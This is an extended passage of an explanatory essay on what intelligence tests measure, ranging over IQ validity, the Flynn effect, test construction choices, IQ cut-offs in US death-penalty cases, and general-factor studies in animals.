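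On this account, whether IQ is a valid measure of general intelligence depends on who is right about g. If Spearman was right, a single ability exists and raises scores on every test, so full-scale IQ is a valid but noisy measure of it. If mutualism is right, no such ability exists, and IQ can't be a valid measure of it, however well IQ predicts job performance. IQ may still be worth calculating as an index, which is how *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* defends it. A vocabulary subtest could be valid under either theory, because people differ in how many words they know and this affects their answers.

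The account also implies that researchers should find out how the attribute produces the answers, rather than collect more correlations. For example, in 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell recorded students' eye movements as the students solved Raven's puzzles and described their reasoning aloud. They then wrote two programs, one that solved about as many puzzles as a typical student and one that matched the best students. The better program could find more abstract rules and keep track of more goals at once. This is evidence that the puzzles measure something more specific than "whatever Raven's Matrices measure", though it doesn't show that the same ability produces vocabulary scores.

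### Scores without the ability, and the reverse

Some of the clearest evidence comes from people who have an ability that a test fails to detect. In the 1980s Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann went shopping at street stalls in Recife, Brazil. Five children aged 9 to 15 who worked there calculated prices and change in their heads and got 98% of the sums right. On a later, more formal test with similar problems, the same children solved 74% of the word problems but only 37% of the bare sums. The sample was tiny, and the test measured arithmetic, not intelligence. But the Wechsler scales have long included mental arithmetic, and an examiner who saw only the results for the bare sums would have badly underrated these children.

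The reverse also happens. Cronbach and Meehl cite work by Stanley Porteus, who designed a maze test. After brain operations, patients did worse on his mazes but not on conventional verbal tests. Porteus concluded that the mazes were the better measure of the ability to plan. Gottfredson's description of intelligence mentions planning, so on her view these patients had lost some intelligence, and verbal tests couldn't detect the loss.

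Practice raises scores too. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 107 samples of people who took a cognitive test more than once, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about four IQ points. The gains were larger when people also had coaching or took an identical form of the test. Spending an hour on an intelligence test is unlikely to make anyone generally more intelligent, but Boring's definition seems to imply that it does, because it increases their capacity to do well in the test.

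Cronbach and Meehl repeat a sensible rule from the test theorist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves both the scores and the pupil's school work, the gain counts in favour of the test, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues analysed 64 studies of repeated testing and found that people gained least on the tests with the highest loadings on g, with a corrected correlation of −1.00 between gains and loadings. So practice seems to improve skill at particular tasks without changing g. Defenders of the tests can therefore say that the scores reflect something practice doesn't change, but the finding also means that two people with the same IQ may differ in g if one of them has practised.

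### Twenty points in thirty years

The Flynn effect is the same problem on the scale of whole countries. A dramatic example comes from the Netherlands, where the army gave nearly every young man the same matrix puzzles. James Flynn, the political scientist the effect is named after, reported that the average rose by 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. By the 1952 norms, about a quarter of the men tested in 1982 would have had IQs above 130, instead of the usual 2%. About the same share of the men tested in 1952 would have had IQs below 70 by the 1982 norms, a score that psychologists associate with intellectual disability.

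Scores have since started to fall in some places. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that average scores among Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991 rose until the men born in the mid-1970s, then fell back to roughly the level of men born in the early 1960s. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, so immigration and differences in who has children can't explain it. In the United States, adults' scores on a free online test also fell between 2006 and 2018 for matrices and verbal reasoning, but rose for rotating shapes mentally. The online scores are weaker evidence than the conscripts' scores, because the kind of person who visits the website may have changed.

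Boring's definition allows two answers to whether Dutch men became more intelligent. If intelligence is the capacity to solve those puzzles, they became much more intelligent, and Norwegian men have lately become less so. If it is an IQ from a test with current norms, nothing changed, because the average is 100 in every generation. The definition rules out a third answer that most people would want to consider, that the men's skill at the puzzles rose more than their intelligence did. To consider it, one has to ask whether a score meant the same thing in 1982 as in 1952.

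Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It holds if people from different groups who have the same ability also have the same expected score. The groups can be men and women, two countries or two generations. If it holds and only g has risen, then each test should rise in proportion to its loading:

gain on a test = loading × gain in g

With the invented loadings from earlier, a rise of 15 points in g would add 12 points to vocabulary, 10.5 to matrices and 9 to digit span. Real gains have not followed this pattern. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the Similarities subtest of the WISC but only about 4 on Vocabulary. No loading exceeds 1, so g would have had to rise by at least 24 points to explain the gain on Similarities. With a loading of 0.8, Vocabulary should then have risen by at least 19. Adding a separate verbal factor doesn't explain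 the difference, since both subtests belong to it.

Flynn's explanation was that people had learned to think in categories. An American in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The examiner wants to hear that both are mammals. Someone who gives the first answer isn't necessarily stupid, but will score lower.

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested the idea formally with five sets of data that compared earlier and later generations on the same tests. Full invariance failed in all five. The gains could not be due only to increases in the common factors that the tests are supposed to measure, although they may have included some real increase in ability. A person from 1950 and a person from today with the same IQ on the same norms may therefore differ in ability. *Evolution, brain size, and the national IQ of peoples* (2010)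 gives the Flynn effect as one reason why today's national IQs can't stand for levels of g supposedly constant since the last ice age.

Wicherts's result counts against equating intelligence with the score, though it doesn't show that the tests are useless for comparing people of the same age and background. Someone who equates the two can't describe the problem. Borsboom and Wijsen (2017), in *Psychology's atomic bomb*, explain that bias requires a true standing for the score to misrepresent. If a score is only an index, there is no such standing, and an item on which one group does unexpectedly badly only shows what that group finds difficult.

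### Order or quantity?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks this whole discussion skips the question of whether intelligence is a quantity. Measuring a length means finding how many times it contains a unit, which makes sense because lengths add up. Nobody has shown that intelligence has this structure. People might differ in intelligence only by rank, as minerals do when geologists order them by which scratches which. In that case there would be no fact about whether the step from 100 to 115 is as big as the step from 115 to 130. Publishers make the steps equal only by choosing to fit scores to a normal curve. Binet had claimed only to rank children. Michell complains that later psychologists assumed intelligence was a quantity without testing whether it was, a habit he called pathological.

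He also objected in 1986 to adding up the answers, as Borsboom and colleagues describe in *Validity and Truth*. Under the strictest theory of measurement, numbers have to preserve observable relations between people. Total scores would do this if anyone who passed one task also passed every easier one. We could then work out from a total exactly which tasks the person had passed. In reality, one person may reach 46 points mostly through vocabulary and another mostly through matrices, and both get the same IQ. By this standard, IQ scores and the scores from nearly all other psychological tests measure nothing.

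One reply is that the standard is too strict because it makes no allowance for chance. Two people of equal ability can pass different items by luck. Statistical models that treat ability as an unobserved variable allow for this.

Another reply is that a quantity doesn't need parts that can be laid end to end. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test for quantity using order alone. Suppose Ann does as well on medium puzzles as Ben does on hard ones, and Ben does as well on easy puzzles as Carla does on medium ones. If ability and difficulty are quantities that add up, Ann should do as well on easy puzzles as Carla does on hard ones. If she doesn't, ability and difficulty don't add up. Michell accepts this method but complains that psychologists hardly use it.

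Supporters of the Rasch model, a widely used statistical model of test answers, say that they do, in effect, use it. The model assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty, and researchers can check whether the data fit. Michell replied that if people made no random errors, they would pass every item below their level and fail every item above it, and the data would show only their order. So the evidence for equal steps comes entirely from the errors, and it seems strange that a more precise test should provide less evidence about quantity.

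Ranks would be enough for most test users, such as a school that wants the top tenth of its applicants. Even the Dutch gain can be stated in ranks, since the average man of 1982 did better than about 91% of the men of 1952. But researchers also average IQs, subtract them and report points gained per decade. These calculations assume that IQ points are all the same size, which isn't guaranteed as it is for pounds on a bathroom scale.

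Borsboom and colleagues conclude that neither logic nor evidence requires choosing one theory of measurement over another. So whether IQ scores measure intelligence is not a purely factual question until we say what counts as measuring.

### One person's score

Nearly all the evidence so far is about differences between people in large groups, but a psychologist usually assesses one person at a time. In the Netherlands, an IQ score can determine whether someone qualifies for special education or certain kinds of care. In *Intelligence tests and the individual* (2024), van Hoogdalem and Bosman argued that this policy is unjustified because the tests are valid and reliable for groups but not for individuals.

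Part of the worry is ordinary measurement error. Suppose a rule gives help to children who score below 70, and a child would average 73 over many sittings. With a typical error of 4.2 points, the child would score below 70 in about one sitting in four, so whether the child gets help depends largely on the day of the test.

A pattern across people need not hold within any of them. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that an unobserved ability can cause differences between people's scores, but that the usual models don't show that it acts within any one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that such a cause has to act within individuals, and Borsboom defended the distinction in *What is causal about individual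 differences?* (2015). If Borsboom is right, "she failed because her g is low" goes beyond the evidence, even if g explains why some people do better than others.

In *On the usefulness of testing intelligence*, Hemker, Timmerman and colleagues (2025) reply that van Hoogdalem and Bosman go too far. They accept some of the concerns about error and circumstances, but think that psychologists who give up standard tests will make more mistakes because they will rely more on subjective judgement, which Binet had designed his scale to avoid. They want psychologists to combine IQ with other valid information, using decision rules fixed in advance.

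Those who defend the tests have the better argument on whether to use them at all. Deciding who gets scarce help means comparing people, and evidence about differences between people is relevant to that, even if it can't explain why a particular child is struggling. But they defend using IQ alongside other information, which doesn't support a rule that turns a child away just for scoring 71.

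## How do the choices of test makers decide who counts as intelligent?

A child who scores 71 might have scored 68 or 75 on a test made of other tasks, and the publisher chose the tasks long before the child sat down. The WISC-V shows how much such a choice can matter. Its full-scale IQ uses seven subtests, but Pearson also offers a second total, the General Ability Index, which drops Digit Span and Coding and keeps the other five. Suppose a child is two standard deviations above average on those five, and exactly average at repeating digits and copying symbols. The z-scores add up to 10 either way. If n subtests correlate r with one another on average, their sum has a standard deviation of

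√(n + n(n − 1)r)

If the subtests correlate at r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is 3.87 for five subtests and 5.29 for seven. Dividing the child's total of 10 by each and converting to the IQ scale gives 139 for five subtests and 128 for seven. A school that requires 130 would admit the child on the first score and refuse on the second. Coding is also timed, so including it lowers the scores of children who are careful or have poor handwriting.

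The language of a test also affects who counts as intelligent. The early Stanford-Binet was mostly verbal, and Akbay notes that it could label people mentally deficient because English wasn't their first language or because they were too anxious to speak. In 1970, lawyers for Mexican American children in California's special classes had them retested in their own language, and their scores rose by about 15 points on average.

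The choice of norm group mattered just as much. Terman drew his 1916 norms mainly from middle-class white children in one part of California and left out the foreign-born. The 1937 revision used about 3,200 people from several states, but they were all white and born in America. The Stanford-Binet norms included no black children until 1972, so before then a black child's IQ was a rank among white children.

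Test makers even decide how scores are distributed, since they can bunch them together or spread them out by changing how many easy, medium and hard items they include. Terman and his co-author Maud Merrill admitted in 1937 that they didn't know whether intelligence follows a normal curve. To find out, they needed a scale with equal units, but they could build one only by assuming the curve. In a passage that Akbay quotes, they regretted "having to assume the answer in advance".

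### Boys, girls and the 1937 Stanford-Binet

The best-documented choice concerns sex differences. On the 1916 scale, girls scored two or three points higher than boys at most ages up to 13, and boys scored higher at 14. Terman reported in his manual that boys did better at arithmetical reasoning, making change and explaining how a president differs from a king, while girls did better at repeating digits, finding rhymes, tying a bow and picking the prettier of two faces. He compared the girls' lead with teachers' ratings and school records, and concluded that it was probably real. He attributed the reversal at 14 to bright girls having already left for high school, where he hadn't tested. But he thought the difference was too small to matter.

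Terman and Merrill then spent ten years on the revision. A 1937 review of their manual, *Measuring Intelligence*, describes two equivalent forms, L and M, which let examiners retest a child with different questions. *Time* reported that two sets of 129 questions had replaced the single set of 90, and that examiners had given the old version to some 250,000 people the year before.

This time Terman and Merrill calculated pass rates for boys and girls separately and dropped tasks that were, in the words Akbay quotes, "relatively less 'fair' to one sex than the other". They kept many other tasks on which the sexes differed, because the ones that favoured boys roughly cancelled the ones that favoured girls.

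An invented example shows how much freedom this gives a test maker. In a large pool of tasks, suppose girls pass 30 of them 10 percentage points more often than boys do, boys have the same advantage on 15 others, and the sexes do equally well on the rest. The average girl then passes 1.5 more tasks than the average boy. If the standard deviation is 10 tasks, and cutting a few tasks barely changes it, the same children can produce any of these results:

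| Tasks dropped | Difference in average IQ |
|---|---|
| None | Girls ahead by 2.25 points |
| 15 that favour girls | None |
| All 30 that favour girls | Boys ahead by 2.25 points |
| All 15 that favour boys | Girls ahead by 4.5 points |

Terman and Merrill built the absence of a sex difference into the 1937 scale, so it wasn't a discovery about boys and girls. Calling a task unfair because girls do better on it assumes that the sexes are equal in whatever the test measures, though in 1916 Terman had thought the evidence pointed to a slight difference.

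The equal averages still show that each sex did better on some tasks, because no selection of items could have balanced the scores if boys had passed more of every kind. *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11* (2003) analysed scores from a different test, taken before the revision by more than 80,000 children, almost everyone born in Scotland in 1921. It found no significant difference between the averages of boys and girls, although people had chosen the items on that test too. Boys were over-represented at both extremes, so more boys than girls had very low scores despite the similar averages.

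Terman and Merrill treated social class differently from sex. On the new scale, children of professional men scored roughly 20 points higher than children of day labourers, and Terman and Merrill left that gap alone. They could have defended it by pointing out that labourers' children also did worse at school, but school records had supported the girls' lead too, and that lead was still removed.

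In 1979 a federal judge, Robert Peckham, barred California from using IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". He observed that test makers had adjusted the tests for differences between the sexes but had never tried to do so for race. A year later John Grady, a federal judge in Chicago, read through the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet items one by one. He considered only nine biased or suspect, including one about pretty faces, and let the city's schools keep using the tests.

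Reading the items is a poor way to find bias, because a question that looks fair may still be harder for one group. Psychologists now compare people from different groups who have the same total score, and look for items on which one group still does worse. This method is much better at finding an occasional biased item, but it assumes that the total score is fair, so it can't detect a disadvantage that affects every item.

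### Why new tests resemble old ones

Publishers have good reasons to check a new test against an old one. The new test has no record of its own, and a psychologist who tested a child at eight wants to compare that score with one at twelve. EBSCO's *Ability tests* notes that revisions of the Stanford-Binet became the model for other individual tests and a means of checking their scales.

The psychologist Ken Richardson thinks the practice is circular. In a passage that Akbay quotes, he calls test construction "a reformatting exercise" that turns teachers' rankings into test rankings. Binet kept tasks whose results agreed with existing opinions of the children, Terman built on Binet's tasks, and later publishers wanted their tests to agree with Terman's. On this view, IQ correlates with school marks partly because of how test makers chose their tasks.

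Judging new tests by their agreement with old ones also tends to keep the content of tests the same, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a new test measures how well people learn a subject over a week, and it correlates 0.5 with the WISC-V. It may be a bad test, or it may measure something important that the WISC-V leaves out. The correlation can't show which, but a publisher who wants agreement will prefer another test of words and patterns that correlates 0.85.

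Defenders can point out that theory has guided changes in the tests' content. Recent revisions have moved towards CHC, the three-layer map of abilities. The 2003 Stanford-Binet tests five broad abilities, each with both verbal and non-verbal tasks. The Wechsler children's test no longer has separate verbal and performance IQs, and it has added tasks such as balancing a pictured scale. CHC can also reveal gaps in a test. For example, it includes the ability to store new material and retrieve it later, which the WISC-V's five main scores omit but a rival battery, the Woodcock-Johnson, tests.

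But CHC was built from earlier tests, and Akbay adds that its revisions follow new findings instead of predicting them. Test makers can use such a theory to find an ability that one battery omits and another measures, but not one that every battery omits.

### Reasoning that earns no points

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has used the following puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there isn't enough information, because they haven't been told whether Anne is married.

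Stanovich argues that standard intelligence tests hardly measure this kind of thinking. Psychologists have devised many tasks that show whether people ignore how common something is, judge evidence by whether it suits their side, or change their choice when someone rewords the options. He counts these as tests of rationality, by which he means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. Definitions of intelligence often mention good decisions, but intelligence tests include no tasks like these.

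The omission matters more for some tasks than for others. Many measures of rational thinking correlate with IQ, and Stanovich's battery correlates with it at around 0.7, so the two share about half their variation. But bias towards one's own side is nearly unrelated to IQ, so a test that included it would rank some people considerably higher or lower.

Stanovich, however, would keep "intelligence" for the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure, and give rationality its own name and test. He thinks that calling every valued ability a kind of intelligence would only add to the prestige of IQ. His position is close to Boring's, and it works as long as people remember that a high IQ doesn't guarantee good judgement, which Stanovich thinks they usually forget.

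The tests also reward particular habits of thought. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where schools and collective farms were just arriving. He showed them pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. A schoolchild would remove the log, because the others are tools. A peasant called Rakmat refused to remove anything, because the saw and the hatchet were no use without wood. Of 26 illiterate peasants from remote villages, 21 grouped objects only by practical situation, as Rakmat did, while all 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

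Luria also told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had only ever seen a black bear and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. His reply fails as an answer to a logic problem, but it is quite a sensible way to treat strangers' claims. Villagers reasoned much better when the problem concerned things they knew, such as growing cotton.

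Luria believed that schooling and new kinds of work had changed how people think. A story from Liberia suggests that some of the change is in how people interpret the question. The psychologist Joseph Glick asked Kpelle farmers to sort objects, and they put the knife with the orange it cuts, saying a wise man would do it this way. When he finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into foods and tools. This is only an anecdote, but the farmers could clearly sort by category, and they would still have lost points for their first answer on a test that required it.

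Sorting by category and accepting premises for the sake of argument are useful in modern schools and offices. This supports using test scores to predict success there, but not calling Rakmat unintelligent.

### A line at seventy

American law has used an IQ cut-off to help decide whether a prisoner may be executed. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. It referred to a medical definition with three parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious limits in everyday skills, and onset before the age of 18. But it left the states to decide who qualified, and many adopted an IQ of about 70 as the cut-off for the first part. On a normal curve, about 2.3% of people score below 70 and 4.8% score below 75, so raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the number of people who fall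 below it.

Daryl Atkins, the prisoner in that case, had scored 59 before his trial. He later scored 74 and 76, and a defence expert suggested that years of dealing with lawyers had given his mind more exercise. In 2005 a jury decided that he wasn't intellectually disabled. (The state later commuted his sentence for unrelated reasons.)

Florida came closest to adopting Boring's definition. In death penalty cases, it treated anyone who scored above 70 as not intellectually disabled and didn't let them present other evidence. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck the rule down and called intellectual disability "a condition, not a number", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) recounts. States now have to allow for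 measurement error and let anyone who scores 75 or below present evidence about everyday functioning, so scores still affect who gets a full hearing.

The age of the norms can matter as much as measurement error. If average scores rise three points per decade, a man who scores 74 against 20-year-old norms would score about 68 against new ones. American courts disagree about whether to correct for this.

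In December 2025 the Court heard *Hamm v. Smith*, a case about how to assess a person who has several IQ scores. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires an IQ of 70 or below. The examiner who recorded the 72 had testified that Smith's true IQ could be as low as 69. A federal district court called it a close case, considered evidence about Smith's life, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed.

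Alabama wanted courts to combine the scores, and suggested several methods, which the Supreme Court of the United States' *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) lists. Applied to Smith, they give different answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Overlap of the three error ranges in the opinion | 72 to 75 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate 0.85 | about 73 |

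The composite is lower than the average because scoring around 74 on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. None of the methods gives Smith a score as low as 70, so the important question was whether to decide the matter by arithmetic at all.

The experts who examined Smith had considered more than his test scores. The state's expert thought Smith's true ability was higher than his score of 74, partly because of how he behaved in conversation. A defence expert thought scores above 70 were consistent with disability, given Smith's school results and trouble with planning. Both believed his intelligence was something more than what the tests had tested, though they disagreed about nearly everything else.

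On 21 May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without answering the question, leaving the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The vote was five to four, according to Oyez. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that no expert in the case had combined the scores by any of Alabama's methods, and that no state legislature or federal appeals court seemed to require it. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that lower courts still had no workable rules. He called it "flagrantly unsound" to rely on the bottom of the error range around a person's lowest score.

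He was right about that rule. Suppose a man's scores would average 75 over many tests, with a typical error of three points. On a single test, the bottom of his error range would be 70 or lower about a quarter of the time. Over five tests, the chance of this happening at least once is about three in four, so he could qualify just by taking more tests. But the appeals court had already said that it weighed all the evidence together instead of using this rule.

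A narrower definition could also have affected people with no court case. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law told Disability Scoop that others might have used it to restrict who qualifies for disability services (*Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined*, 2026).

Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee the outcome either. A month after the dismissal, the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution, but that he is now likely to be executed.

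## Can animals be given intelligence tests?

In 1923 psychologists usually tested an animal's intelligence by giving it a maze to learn or a puzzle box to open. Boring thought that such a task measures a special ability along with the common factor, and he refused to count it as an intelligence test "unless observational correlation establishes a relationship". He also doubted that the animal experiments then under way could settle whether people inherit their intelligence.

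Nobody can meet this condition strictly, because the same individuals would have to run the maze and take the Stanford-Binet, and rats cannot explain words such as "pity" and "envy". Researchers have settled for a weaker version, in which they give a group of animals several different tasks and see whether the scores correlate. If they do, the tasks measure something in common, though the common factor in mice need not be the same as the one in people.

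Such correlations describe differences among individual mice, so they don't show whether rats are more intelligent than mice. Individual mice might differ in general ability even if the average mouse and the average rat were equally able.

### Fifty-six mice

In the 1930s and 1940s, researchers found positive correlations between scores on different tasks in mice, rats and chicks. Most of the tasks were mazes, so the animals may have differed only in how well they navigated. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested mice on five tasks that make different demands. The mice had to associate a signal with something unpleasant, hold back from a move that would be punished, learn a route, pick out an odour, and swim to a hidden platform. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later account of this work, the team used 56 mice from a genetically mixed strain because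 laboratory mice are often too alike to study individual differences. Every correlation was positive, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation.

This is close to the 40% often reported for people, but the percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of tasks. If n tasks all correlate r with one another, the largest factor accounts for

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

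Five unrelated tasks would give 20%, and chance would usually raise this to a little under 30% in a sample of 56. The tasks need an average correlation of only about 0.22 to reach 38%, while ten human subtests need 0.33 to reach 40%.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found an average of only 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. This seems to conflict with Matzel's result, but the formula shows that the two are much the same, since an average correlation of 0.185 across five tasks gives a largest factor of 35%. The correlation is more informative than the size of the factor, because squaring it shows that two tasks share only about 3% of their variance, so an animal's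 score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on another.

The true relationship may be stronger if the measurements were noisy. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) points out that researchers often don't know how reliable their animal tasks are, so they can't tell a real lack of shared ability from imprecise measurement. If we guess that each task had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average correlation to 0.37, which would be a respectable figure for people.

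### What the mice have in common

In 2006, Matzel's team tested whether some mice might do well on every test because they are fearless or athletic, not because they are cleverer. The team took 21 other measurements from 43 mice, including their running and swimming speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Physical ability and direct measures of fear didn't explain the general factor. Mice with high general scores did explore more, but exploring doesn't seem to be the cause of their high scores. In separate experiments, anti-anxiety drugs and early experience of new places both made mice explore more without improving their general scores.

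Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review this work and think the factor in mice may deserve to be called general intelligence. Mice with high scores also pay attention more selectively, search a complex maze more efficiently, and are better at working out by elimination what a new item means. Training working memory in mice raised the general factor, mostly by improving attention. This is better evidence than the correlations alone, but most of it is lacking for primates.

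Several of the commentaries published with the review object to the step from a general factor to general intelligence. Rosalind Arden, who had found a general factor in border collies, argues with Brendan Zietsch that one should turn up in nearly every species. Random changes to a complicated system usually do harm, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to make them all worse. Animals with more harmful mutations would then do worse on everything, even if the species had only a collection of separate skills. (Other commentators revive Thomson's and van der Maas's ways of getting a general factor without a general ability.)

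Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that the review contains no species in which a large, well-designed search for a general factor failed. If every species has one, its presence can't show which species are generally intelligent. Song sparrows are a possible exception. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that it took two factors to explain their scores, while most other birds gave results like those of mice and people, but the sparrows' scores may just have been unreliable from year to year.

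The tasks may also have more in common than they seem to. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) mentions a proposal that animals rely more on associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another) where people would look for a rule. A mouse that forms associations quickly would do well on tasks involving odours, routes and alarm signals. Boring could still have called this a common factor, but it is much narrower than what Gottfredson means by reasoning and planning.

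### Chimpanzees and two-year-olds

The evidence for chimpanzees is more divided. In 2010 Esther Herrmann's team analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 human two-year-olds on 15 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was or comparing quantities, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze. The team found no general factor in either group. They used two factors to explain the chimpanzees' scores, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, and three to explain the children's.

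If this shows that chimpanzees lack general intelligence, it also shows that human toddlers lack it. Van der Maas and colleagues might accept that, since mutualism predicts weak correlations early in life. Burkart and colleagues suspect that the problem is the battery, because human intelligence tests rarely include social tasks, and scores on some of Herrmann's tasks hardly varied, which leaves little to correlate.

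In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 tasks from the same battery to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. The results held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later, and the general score had a heritability of 0.53. But the tasks' loadings on the factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

The two teams also analysed their scores differently. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains in advance and checked how well the scores fitted. Hopkins's team extracted the largest factor without rotating it, and found that it was stronger than one would expect from random data. When they rotated their factors, the general factor seemed to disappear, although the scores were the same. Thurstone had made the point that correlations alone can't establish which rotation is right. Hopkins's result shows that chimpanzees' scores on different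 tasks are somewhat correlated, which is all that Boring's condition requires, but it doesn't show that the chimpanzees have one ability instead of two.

Results for other species come from small samples. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and found a general factor. The table lists four other samples from the review by Burkart and colleagues, with the approximate average correlation implied by each percentage.

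| Animals | Tasks | Largest factor | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| 21 bowerbirds (another study) | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |

The two highest figures are weaker evidence of a general factor than they appear. The macaque sample included very old animals, and if old monkeys do worse on every task, age alone will produce a general factor. With only 11 birds, even six unrelated tasks would typically produce a largest factor that explains well over 30% of the variance.

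### Success outside the laboratory

Charles Locurto, who has searched for a general factor in mice with mixed results, thinks the animal work lacks evidence from outside the tests, which Lippmann had demanded from those who tested people. Researchers have mostly validated the factor in mice by adding more laboratory tasks.

The few studies that examine whether general scores are related to survival or reproduction have mixed results. Males with higher general scores had more success in mating in the sample of 21 bowerbirds, but not in the sample of 11. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) reports a link with survival, whereas *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) found that wild birds with higher general scores raised fewer chicks to the point of leaving the nest.

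It isn't clear how these results should affect our view of the tests. Burkart and colleagues expect that a clever animal may not have more offspring, because it gives up something else for its brain, such as watching for predators. Nobody would reject an IQ test because high scorers had small families, but for people we can compare scores with performance at school and work instead. It's hard to say what the equivalent would be for a robin.

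### Ranking the primates

Researchers can rank species by comparing their average scores on many tasks. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as reaching around a barrier, choosing the string with food attached, and picking the odd one out. A single general factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, with the great apes at the top. The factor also correlated with brain size.

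In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of new behaviour, learning from others, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation, and it correlated with the factor Deaner found in laboratory tests. This agreement is the best evidence for a ranking, because the two methods have little in common.

Both methods have problems. The biologist David Shuker and colleagues point out that a large group contains more animals that might do something interesting while a researcher is watching. Species that live in large groups will therefore have more reports of every kind, and this alone would make the counts correlate. Ludwig Huber, who studies animal cognition, adds that an ability can be missing from published reports. Observers have rarely reported true imitation in marmosets and their relatives, but careful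 experiments have shown that marmosets can do it.

Direct comparisons, in which researchers give several species the same tasks, mostly don't support a single ranking. Before Herrmann's team looked for factors, it had compared the chimpanzees and children with 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees and children did equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did far better on the social ones. Another group gave the battery to baboons and long-tailed macaques for *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012). According to *A Modular Mind?* (2012), differences in particular domains could explain how these monkeys differed from the apes, but a general factor couldn't. A later team adapted the battery for birds and published *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). Raven brains are tiny compared with a chimpanzee's, although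 crows and parrots have as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

The ranking of closely related species can depend entirely on the choice of tasks. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, found that bonobos did better on tasks about other minds and social causes, while chimpanzees did better on tasks about tools and physical causes. Anyone who added up the scores could therefore make either species come out as more intelligent by including more of the tasks it does better on. Terman and Merrill could have favoured boys or girls in the same way in 1937, but unlike someone comparing species, they had a reason to aim for equal scores.

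Burkart and colleagues reply that direct comparisons tend to involve species of similar general ability, so special skills and noisy individual scores obscure the general factor. This is plausible for bonobos and chimpanzees, but less convincing for macaques and apes, which should differ enough in general ability for the difference to show. A ranking that puts apes above lemurs may well be right, but the evidence doesn't support assigning each species an IQ.

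### Rats swim and mice would rather not

Any comparison between species also assumes that the task is equally fair to both. In a well-known case, this assumption failed for the Morris water maze, a standard test of spatial memory. The experimenter puts an animal into a round pool with a platform hidden just under the surface. The animal swims until it finds the platform and climbs out. On later trials it starts from other places around the edge, so it has to remember where the platform is relative to things it can see in the room.

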